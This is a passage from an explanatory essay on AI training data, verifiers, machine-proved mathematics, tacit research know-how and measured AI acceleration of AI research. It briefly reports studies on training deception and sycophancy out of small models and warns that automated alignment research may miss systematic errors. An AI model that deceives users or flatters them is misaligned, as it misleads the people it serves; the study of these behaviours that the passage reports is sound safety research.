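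The larger saving in work comes from what the model already knows. An R1 rule did nothing outside the situation it described, and its author had to state every condition. A demonstration can improve a model's answers to questions its author never considered, as the demonstrations used to train InstructGPT did. Someone writing a skill can say "check that the values match" without defining a value or a match. But nobody can be sure how far a demonstration's effect will extend, or that an agent will follow an instruction every time.

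### Has the bottleneck returned?

Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable. As Mercor's chief executive, Foody has an obvious interest in this claim. Spending has indeed grown, but that is ambiguous evidence. Companies may be buying more expert data because it has become more profitable to use, and a supplier that can double its sales in four months does not seem to be short of experts.

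The uneven abilities of current models are better evidence. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* (July 2026) reports the views of Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI to start a data company. He says existing data hardly cover most economically important skills, and that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol succeed at complex bioinformatics analyses only about 30 per cent of the time. A recording of an expert at work shows one good way to do a job but not whether the alternatives would have been worse, so it is hard to turn into a score. Scale AI's head of environments also told Kantrowitz that what a model learns in one environment has limited transfer to others.

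SkillsBench is a more controlled test because Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills before starting. These agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they did with no skills. They sometimes never opened the files they had written, or had confidently stated errors in them. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports that an agent's own skills helped, but less than human-written ones. At least on these tasks, people had useful knowledge that the models could not supply for themselves.

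One argument against a return is that a small amount of human data can have a large effect, as InstructGPT and LIMA suggest. Another is that models are taking over some of the work. To build their 138 programming tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues had agents search the records of 12 software projects, set up each project, describe the tasks and write the tests. People then reviewed the results and corrected some of the tests. Snorkel uses AI for much of its quality control, and Micro1 has begun to sell data that it generates automatically, such as descriptions of videos.

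Replacing the experts entirely is riskier. Wang and colleagues criticise an earlier test for which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both the criteria and the reference answers. Gemini then scored over 97 per cent, far ahead of every other model. Snorkel's chief executive, Alex Ratner, told Reuters he expects all useful training data to need both human input and automation for the foreseeable future, though his company sells such data.

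On balance, the bottleneck has returned in a narrower form. Companies no longer need people to write down most of what a model should know, but they still need experts in fields where little practical knowledge is published or where no program can tell good work from bad. Spending money eases this shortage much faster than it did for Cyc, because thousands of experts can write in ordinary language at the same time. A rubric doesn't necessarily limit a model to the ability of the person who wrote it, since people can often recognise a better answer than they could have written. But a rubric gives no credit for good ideas that its criteria don't cover.

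## Training on material the machine makes itself, 2017 to 2026

Paid experts can write thousands of examples, but a large language model trains on trillions of tokens, and the supply of published text is limited. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) first estimated that AI companies would use up high-quality text, such as books, news and scientific papers, before 2026. They moved the date later in a 2024 revision, after other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages were about as useful as curated collections, and that a model could train on the same text several times and still learn from it. The revision estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens and projected that the largest training sets would reach that size between 2026 and 2032. Companies would reach it slightly sooner if they overtrained their models, which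 means using more text than Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter to get a small model that is cheap to run.

Alibaba reported in April 2025 that it had trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of that stock. If training sets grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, the largest would reach 300 trillion tokens in the second half of 2027. The stock could be three times larger or smaller, but at that growth rate the difference would move the date by little more than a year.

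Companies have begun to add synthetic data, which is material produced by a model, to their training data. Microsoft reported in December 2024 that synthetic data made up 40 per cent of the training mixture for Phi-4, a fairly small model. On tests of mathematics and science, Phi-4 beat GPT-4o, which had helped to generate that data.

### Model collapse

Synthetic data can also make a model worse. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They called this model collapse. It resembles NELL's semantic drift, except that the model loses true information as well as adding false information.

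When each model learns only from the previous model's output, rare facts disappear first. Suppose a fact appears in one passage in a thousand, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 passages. There is a 37 per cent chance (0.999^1000) that none of them mentions the fact, in which case neither the next model nor any later one can learn it.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues pointed out that this process mostly replaces the original text, which a company would have no reason to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), they kept the original data, added each generation's output to it, and found no collapse. They also proved a version of the result for linear regression, a simple statistical model. If each round replaces the data, the error after *n* rounds is *n* times the error after the first. If the data accumulate, the error is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …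 + 1/*n*² times the first-round error, which stays below 1.65 times however many rounds there are.

Training on the growing mixture can avoid collapse, but *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that the resulting model can still be worse than one trained on the real data alone. This is expected, because a model's unfiltered output contains no information about the world that the model did not already have.

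### What a verifier adds

A verifier is a procedure that checks whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker or a set of tests for a program. It supplies information the model lacks about which of its answers are right.

If a model answers a question correctly 20 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one right answer in 16 independent tries is 1 − 0.8^16, or about 97 per cent. With a perfect checker, which keeps only the right answers, the model can train on a correct answer to nearly every such question. If the checker also passes 10 per cent of wrong answers, then out of 100 answers it keeps the 20 right ones and 8 of the 80 wrong ones, so about 71 per cent of what it keeps is right. On harder questions, where the model is right less often, wrong answers make up a much larger share of what the checker keeps.

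| Chance that one try is right | Chance of a right answer in 16 tries | Share of kept answers that are right, with the imperfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | 71% |
| 5% | 56% | 34% |
| 1% | 15% | 9% |

Repeated rounds can help. If training on the set that was 71 per cent right made the model right 71 per cent of the time, 96 per cent of its new answers that passed the same checker would be right. But this assumes that the checker passes wrong answers at random, whereas NELL's learners sometimes shared a mistake.

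### From Go to mathematics

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, had a perfect verifier, because the rules of Go determine who has won. For each position, its network produced a probability *p* for every move and a prediction *v* of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The program then ran 1,600 simulations, guided by the network, to arrive at better move probabilities, π. At the end of the game it also had the actual result, *z*. Training reduced

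(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*,

along with a small penalty on large parameters. The network therefore learned to predict the winner and to favour immediately the moves that it had previously needed a search to find. The next search started from this better network. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

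In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford used a similar loop, called STaR, to teach a language model to reason. They had a 6-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning on questions from CommonsenseQA, kept the reasoning that led to right answers, trained the model on it and repeated the process. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the answer and had it write reasoning that led there. The model answered 72.5 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 60 per cent for the same model trained only on the answers. GPT-3, about 30 times as large, scored 73 per cent after training on the answers. But STaR checked only the final choice. Each question had five options, so a random guess would be right a fifth of the time, and some of the reasoning the model learned from must have been bad.

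OpenAI's Polu, Han and Sutskever used a stricter check that year. Their model wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Each round of training on successful proofs let the model prove slightly harder statements. It proved 41 per cent of a standard set of competition problems, up from the previous best of 29 per cent.

The Chinese company DeepSeek did this on a much larger scale for R1-Zero, which it described in January 2025. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and simple programs compared its mathematical answers with known ones or ran its code against tests. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0. DeepSeek then subtracted the group's average from each score and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer's score becomes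 +1.73 and each wrong one's −0.58. Training makes answers with positive adjusted scores more likely. On a 2024 competition for strong American school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. It also began to write longer arguments and recheck its steps, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of this. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek began training the finished R1 on a few thousand readable examples.

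People still had to supply R1-Zero's questions. In May 2025 Andrew Zhao and colleagues removed this step with Absolute Zero, in which one model both sets and solves programming puzzles. A puzzle might give a program and an input and ask for the output, or give the program and an output and ask for a possible input. Running the program checks the answer. The model receives a reward of 0.75 for setting a puzzle that it solves a quarter of the time, but nothing for one that it always or never solves, which favours puzzles that are difficult but possible. This training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4, nearly two points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. The "zero" applies only to this last stage, because the model had already been pretrained on a huge amount of human-written code.

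### Does this training add ability?

Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning mostly does not give models the ability to solve new kinds of problems. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original models, before that training, overtook them with dozens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, with 128 attempts per problem, an original 32-billion-parameter model was ahead by about 9 percentage points.

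An invented example shows how training can make a model more reliable but narrower. Suppose the original model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems on a single attempt. After training, it has a 90 per cent chance on seven of them and no chance on the other three. With one attempt per problem, its expected score rises from 5 to 63 per cent. With 128 attempts per problem, the original model would almost certainly solve all ten, while the trained one would solve only seven.

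Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied that an original model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. Answers in the American competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64 per cent chance of including the right one. When they counted only answers with sound reasoning, as judged by another model, the trained model stayed ahead. The other main reply came from Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, who trained a small model for much longer than usual and on more kinds of problem. It learned to solve some puzzles that the original model had failed no matter how many attempts it was given.

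These findings can be reconciled. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question under R1-Zero's method. When the model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of solving a problem, 16 tries produce a right answer only 1.6 per cent of the time. But if practice on easier problems raises the chance to 2 per cent, 16 tries produce one 28 per cent of the time, and the model can start learning from the harder problem. Short training would then mainly bring out what pretraining supplied, while long training on problems of increasing difficulty could go further. Reliability is also very useful in itself, since nobody without a verifier can use a model that is right once in a thousand attempts.

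### Past the human frontier

R1-Zero was trained against an answer key, so it could learn only from questions that people had already answered. A proof checker, or a program that measures how well a design works, can also grade attempts at problems that no one has solved.

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves programs by trial and selection. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. EURISKO had refined its fleets in much the same way, but its proposed changes were far cruder. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969, and anyone can check the new method by working through the algebra. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result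 in about 75 per cent and improved on it in about 20 per cent.

According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and in October 2026 published 722 manuscripts containing 372 groups of results. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that 63 per cent of the 372 are full solutions, which is about 234 problems, or 6 per cent of those the model tried.

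A 6 per cent success rate matters little if a verifier can pick out the successes, but only 42 per cent of the results came with complete Lean proofs, so mathematicians have to check the rest. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI revised another 14. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory and found seven notable, and only one had a Lean proof.

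### What Lean can certify

Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that checks each step of a proof against basic rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written separate versions of the kernel in several languages, because two versions are unlikely to share a bug. The kernel can certify that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what its author says in English, or that an accompanying paper contains the same proof. When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems.

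*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) examines OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It compares OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and finds that the code often assumes stronger bounds than the paper does, so the Lean check does not guarantee the written proof. Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who led the comparison, still thinks the code contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

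The most striking October result concerned the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that all the non-trivial zeros of a function closely connected to the prime numbers have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's manuscript claimed a weaker result, called the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", that no zeros have a real part above 7/8. A second manuscript gave a boundary of 11/12. In *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, kwnorton cites the mathematician Alexander Dunn's view that the 11/12 proof is correct.

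On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies both the statement and the proof. The code proves exactly the version of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had vetted, so it avoids the main doubt about OpenAI's formal statements. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. A proof that no zeros lie off the 1/2 line also rules out zeros above 7/8, so the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is true whether or not OpenAI's argument for it is sound.

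Alpöge's result is less clear evidence of what a machine can discover alone. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes a note in which Alpöge says he was combining two ideas in a simpler setting and chose the analogous setting for the full problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. Experts told Quanta Magazine, for its article *Transformation*, that they could not make sense of his outline without the code. They can be confident that the hypothesis is true but have yet to learn much from the proof.

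By the end of November, other important claims had received less scrutiny. In October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how quickly a computer can solve certain logical puzzles, and published it with a Lean proof. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that two of the people who proposed the hypothesis were examining the result but said their involvement did not certify it. OpenAI had not published its 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the 372 groups of results to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

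Machines can therefore go beyond what people know in mathematics, sometimes within hours. How far beyond is harder to judge, because much of this work connected ideas that people had already published. Dunn called the quasi-Riemann proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. Nobody knows how many such connections remain to be found. Outsiders also cannot tell how much of the model's ability came from training on checked answers, because OpenAI has not released the model.

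### Fields without a cheap check

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton argued in their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience" that AI should now learn mainly by acting and observing the results. They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more. For everyday tasks, they suggest rewards based on measurements of the world. A health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. The user's feedback would determine which measurements count.

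The usual objection is that few fields have a verifier as accurate and cheap to run as Lean. Sleep quality, for example, measures only part of a person's health, and exam results arrive months after the lesson. An OpenAI researcher who worked on a 2025 mathematics model told Scientific American that the tasks that matter for general intelligence will not be easy to mark as right or wrong. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, a model might be able to solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

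Training a model to do the checking is a partial answer. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao said of olympiad proofs, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. That November, DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model to grade written proofs, using a limited number of expert marks, and had then used that model to train another to write proofs. The second model reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Experts can supply marks for other kinds of work too, but a learned grader makes mistakes. In the calculation above, a checker that passed one wrong answer in ten was nearly useless on problems the model solved 1 per cent of the time.

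A better grader would not speed up experiments. If each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games had been a day-long laboratory test, a company running 1,000 tests at once would have needed more than 13 years. Lenat and Feigenbaum's point about cancer research still applies to such experiments. Simulation can replace some tests, but only where the simulator is accurate.

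## Research know-how that nobody has written down

A verifier can show whether an idea worked, but somebody first has to choose the idea and decide how to test it. Experienced researchers can judge which experiment to run next, when a surprising result is probably a bug, and when to give up on an approach, but they mostly leave this judgement out of their papers. A model trained on papers may therefore have learned a great deal about AI research and still do it badly. Pretraining doesn't refute this form of the bottleneck argument, which can hold even if machines can absorb whatever people have written.

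### Polanyi and the TEA laser

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, summed up the general problem in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell". Feigenbaum noticed the same problem in his experts but thought patient interviewing would overcome it.

In 1974 the British sociologist Harry Collins published a study of physicists trying to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. He found no laboratory that had built a working one from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had all been in touch with people who had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff moves. Talking to someone who knew about the laser but had not built one was not enough.

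Some of what the visitors learned was ordinary. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not how long the wires should be, and long wires could stop the laser from working. Some physicists were also withholding details from competitors, so tacit knowledge was only part of the problem. In 2001 Collins distinguished between what scientists conceal, what they don't think to mention, what they can only demonstrate, and what they do without realising it matters. An interviewer would miss most of this knowledge, but a complete record of the work might contain a lot of it.

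### What AI researchers leave out

AI papers omit a lot, even though most of the research happens on computers and should be easier to record than laser building. In 2023 five researchers, most of them at Google, released a guide to tuning neural networks and complained in it that authors gloss over how they reached their results to tell a cleaner story. Meta was unusually open in 2022, when it published the logbook for OPT-175B, a language model about the size of GPT-3. Hardware failures had forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months. When training became unstable, the engineers went back to an earlier copy of the network and made the training steps smaller.

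A laboratory's internal records contain much more than its papers, though some of the reasoning leaves no trace.

| Know-how | Where a laboratory can find it | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | Experiment logs, agent transcripts | Why someone expected the run to work |
| Tuning habits | Code histories | Settings that someone ruled out without a test |
| Infrastructure tricks | Code fixes, chat messages | How an engineer recognised the fault |
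| Choice of problem | Planning documents, chat messages | Problems that nobody pursued, and why |

AI agents record more of their work than people do, because a transcript includes every command, every result and often some written reasoning, even when the project fails. AI companies rarely disclose how much of this record they keep or whether they train models on it.

### Replicating papers

Replicating a paper without its authors' code is a fairly direct test of how much they left out. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether AI agents could replicate 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers worked with the papers' authors to split the task into 8,316 requirements that a program could mark as met or not. The best agent in the main test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21 per cent in up to 12 hours.

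On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6 per cent. Machine learning PhD students and graduates scored 41.4 per cent after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts at each paper. o1 was ahead at first, but its score hardly rose after the first hour.

The papers were incomplete even for this purpose, so Starace and colleagues had to add clarifications from the original authors. This resembles the TEA laser case, except that the authors could supply the missing details in writing when asked. Much of what a paper omits is therefore unwritten but not tacit.

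A full run of the test cost about $8,000 per model, plus marking, so some later researchers have used a cheaper version that marks the code without running it. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses this version, on which o1 had scored 43.4 per cent. In late 2025 a group at the University of Hong Kong reported that its DeepCode system scored 75.9 per cent on three papers, slightly above the 72.4 per cent for people with doctoral training. Starace and colleagues had found only a weak correlation between scores on the two versions, so DeepCode's score doesn't establish that agents can now reproduce the results. Replication also doesn't test the choice of question and method, since the paper supplies both.

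### Predicting which idea will work

Choosing well among ideas is closer to research judgement. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether language models could predict which of two competing methods from published papers had done better on a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers. It chose correctly in 77 per cent of 1,585 newer pairs, while the strongest models without this training did no better than chance.

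They also gave 45 of the harder pairs to 25 specialists in language processing, five for each pair. The specialists' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9 per cent) and the trained system on 29 (64.4 per cent). Someone guessing at random would get 29 or more right about 4 per cent of the time, so the size of the system's lead is uncertain. Surprisingly, the specialists did no better than chance, which may mean that models are not missing much human skill at this task. However, the specialists spent only about nine minutes on each pair and could not run a small test first, as a working researcher can.

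Training on bare results helped, but when Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own successful explanations, much as STaR had done, its accuracy was only 48 per cent. The version trained on bare results learned to make judgements without learning to explain them, which resembles tacit knowledge in a person.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got a similar result with a much smaller model. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and trained a model with 8 billion parameters. It was right 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5. A version that had to give its reasons scored 71.4 per cent.

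Published papers are a biased source for this kind of training because researchers seldom write up the ideas they abandon. Wen and colleagues therefore also tested their system on 35 unpublished ideas that other researchers had already tried, and it was right 63.6 per cent of the time. That accuracy is useful for deciding what to try first but far from reliable.

### Two unpublished questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the most realistic test so far. The researchers gave an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model for tables of data was built to handle. For each question,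 the agent had six days, $3,000 for its own computing and further credit for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers on the conference's scale from 1 to 6 and gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented computers that kept crashing, although 9 of the 11 collaborators who made predictions had expected errors the agents could not resolve. Their opening ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own early approaches. But when an idea did badly in a small test, the agents dropped it too soon and moved on to something less ambitious. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both spent less than half of their computing budgets and wrote thorough papers about things that had not worked.

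Some of these failures had nothing to do with unwritten knowledge. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which the agents had in writing. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and raised many of the criticisms that the human reviewers made later, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Models could apparently recognise weak research and still fail to act on the criticism. Even their ability to recognise it is uncertain, because both papers were bad and the stricter AI reviewers might have rejected a good one too.

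Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software and saw most of the same problems. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing the best one properly.

Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The reviewers had also already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the project's leaders disclose that they are publicly sceptical that runaway self-improvement is near. But they released the reviews, and the complaints are specific. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals, failed, and concluded that no signal could work. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, so the results are better evidence about mid-2026 agents than about a lasting limit on what agents can do. They also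 report that agents now reproduce published research far better than they did two years ago.

### Automated researchers and 28 people

AI agents do much better when every idea is scored quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents using Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and a separate program then scored how much of the gap to perfect behaviour the method had closed.

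For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the agents could see their scores and try again, while the researchers had one attempt. On three of the problems, every human idea either scored zero or was disqualified for making the model significantly worse at other tasks, failures that one trial run might have revealed.

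The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of two points, the highest score would be about five points too high. Luck does not explain everything, because the top methods also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The experiment is much better evidence that repeated trials are valuable than that the agents have better judgement than people.

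Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests that expert guidance on method adds little when trials take few resources. However, people had already chosen the problems and the tests, which is a large part of research judgement.

The agents also described each method in a short paper before seeing its score, then posted the result and the code to a shared forum. On one problem, removing the forum cut the score from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent, and in a separate comparison, removing the initial survey of published work cut it from 29.4 to 20.7. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences may be partly due to chance. If the differences are real, the agents were learning from written knowledge as well as from trial and error.

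### Learning from what experts do

Another way round the problem is to watch experts instead of asking them to explain themselves. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried this with mathematics tutoring for children in the first five years of school. They gave GPT-4o a set of 320 conversations that ended in a pupil's mistake, each with a novice's reply and an expert's. GPT-4o wrote out the steps the experts seemed to follow. An earlier group had produced a three-step guide by interviewing four expert tutors.

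About 450 people who had never tutored mathematics then replied to other pupils' mistakes, and GPT-4o rated the replies from 0 to 10. They scored 0.84 points below the experts without guidance, 0.43 points below with the interview guide, and level with the experts with GPT-4o's guide.

The paper's title overstates this result. The advantage of GPT-4o's guide over the interview guide was almost entirely in how caring the replies sounded, with no significant difference in how useful they were. In GPT-4o's guide, tutors begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and around 60 per cent of the replies opened with something like "Great job". The interview guide is mostly a list of options, and encouragement is just one of many, so layout may explain part of the gap. When Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o write the replies itself, those based on general teaching tips from university websites were about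 as good overall as those based on its guide, but less useful.

Tutoring is also much easier to learn from than research. Each decision takes a minute, the situation fits into four messages, and the data include both an expert's and a novice's response to the same mistake. Research records rarely contain two people's responses to the same puzzling result, and months may pass before anyone knows who was right. The method might work for small, frequent decisions, such as whether a strange training curve means a bug. Nobody has yet tried it on the choice of a research problem, where there are far fewer examples.

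### Apprenticeship, records or trial

Collins's laboratory studies support the view that research takes apprenticeship, and King thinks human scientists are still better at tacitly understanding experiments and spotting important questions. The performance of Kirgis's agents fits this view, since they had access to the literature but used it poorly. But it could be explained equally well by their models having trained mainly on published work, which includes few failed projects, or by the lack of a program that could score the quality of their papers. The evidence for apprenticeship would be stronger if a model trained on a good laboratory's complete records still made worse decisions than people who had spent a few months there.

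If records are enough, a model should improve when it learns from them. Wen's and Mule's results support this for the task of choosing between two ideas. A better test would be to train one copy of a model on a laboratory's code histories, messages and failed runs, and another on the same amount of published work. Both would then attempt unpublished questions like Kirgis's, and the authors would review the papers without knowing which copy wrote each one. No company seems to have published such a comparison.

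Rediscovery by trial has produced the most impressive results, in Chen's experiment, but it depends on quick experiments. If each half-hour training run had taken a week, 150 of them would have kept the five agents busy for 30 weeks. It also depends on a score that people can trust. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that research on making AI systems safe includes many vague tasks in which neither people nor agents would notice a systematic error. In those tasks, more trials could simply produce more convincing mistakes. The best evidence for this route would be agents that practised only on short, scored projects and then made good decisions in long, unscored ones.

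For now, trial and error seems sufficient for problems that can be scored quickly and reliably. For other problems, records look more promising than the strict apprenticeship view implies, because AI researchers learn so much from colleagues through code and messages. Apprenticeship may itself come to produce records, since when a researcher tells an agent to drop an approach or check a result for a bug, the transcript preserves both the correction and the work that prompted it. AI companies report that agents already do much of their research work under supervision, so the companies are probably collecting many such corrections.

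## Measuring the self-improvement loop, 2025 to 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their research is now done by AI. If AI is speeding up the development of better AI, that casts doubt on the old argument's conclusion that no machine can quickly raise its own competence. But most of these figures track the amount of work done, which is easier to measure than progress, and the companies collected the figures themselves.

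### What the companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines in production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines regardless of quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

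In September, Anthropic introduced an index of how far it had automated its research and development. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises. By this definition, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It did none of the work with full autonomy. The ratings are Claude's assessment of its own role, and a task that Claude leads may contribute little to the next model.

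OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that by its own measurements the company now has an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agents' work for every day of human work, which is closer to Hall's army of copies than to his single machine. But in the six months before the report, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary.

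### Can researchers judge their own speed?

In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested how much AI helps experienced open-source developers. It randomly assigned each of their tasks to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had saved them about 20 per cent of their time.

In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that developers from the original group now took 18 per cent less time with AI (plausible range: 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). For newly recruited developers, the estimate was only 4 per cent less. METR warned that the true gain could be much higher among the developers and tasks missing from the experiment. These trials are now dated as evidence of AI's abilities, but they are still a good reason to distrust self-reports. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic staff survey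 for its small sample and question framing, and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk.

### An outside assessment

Anthropic later let METR examine its internal data, including test scores for unreleased models and figures on staff and computing power. METR also interviewed about 15 employees during the 11-week review. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development.

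Its main measure was an index that combines many benchmark scores. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that Anthropic's models had gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives METR's tentative estimate that AI's help accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

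The estimated speed-up depends on the models and methods used. The first two rows of the table are Anthropic's own estimates, as reported by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement).

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | At least 1.5 times |
| Later Claude Haiku system card | About 1.7 times |
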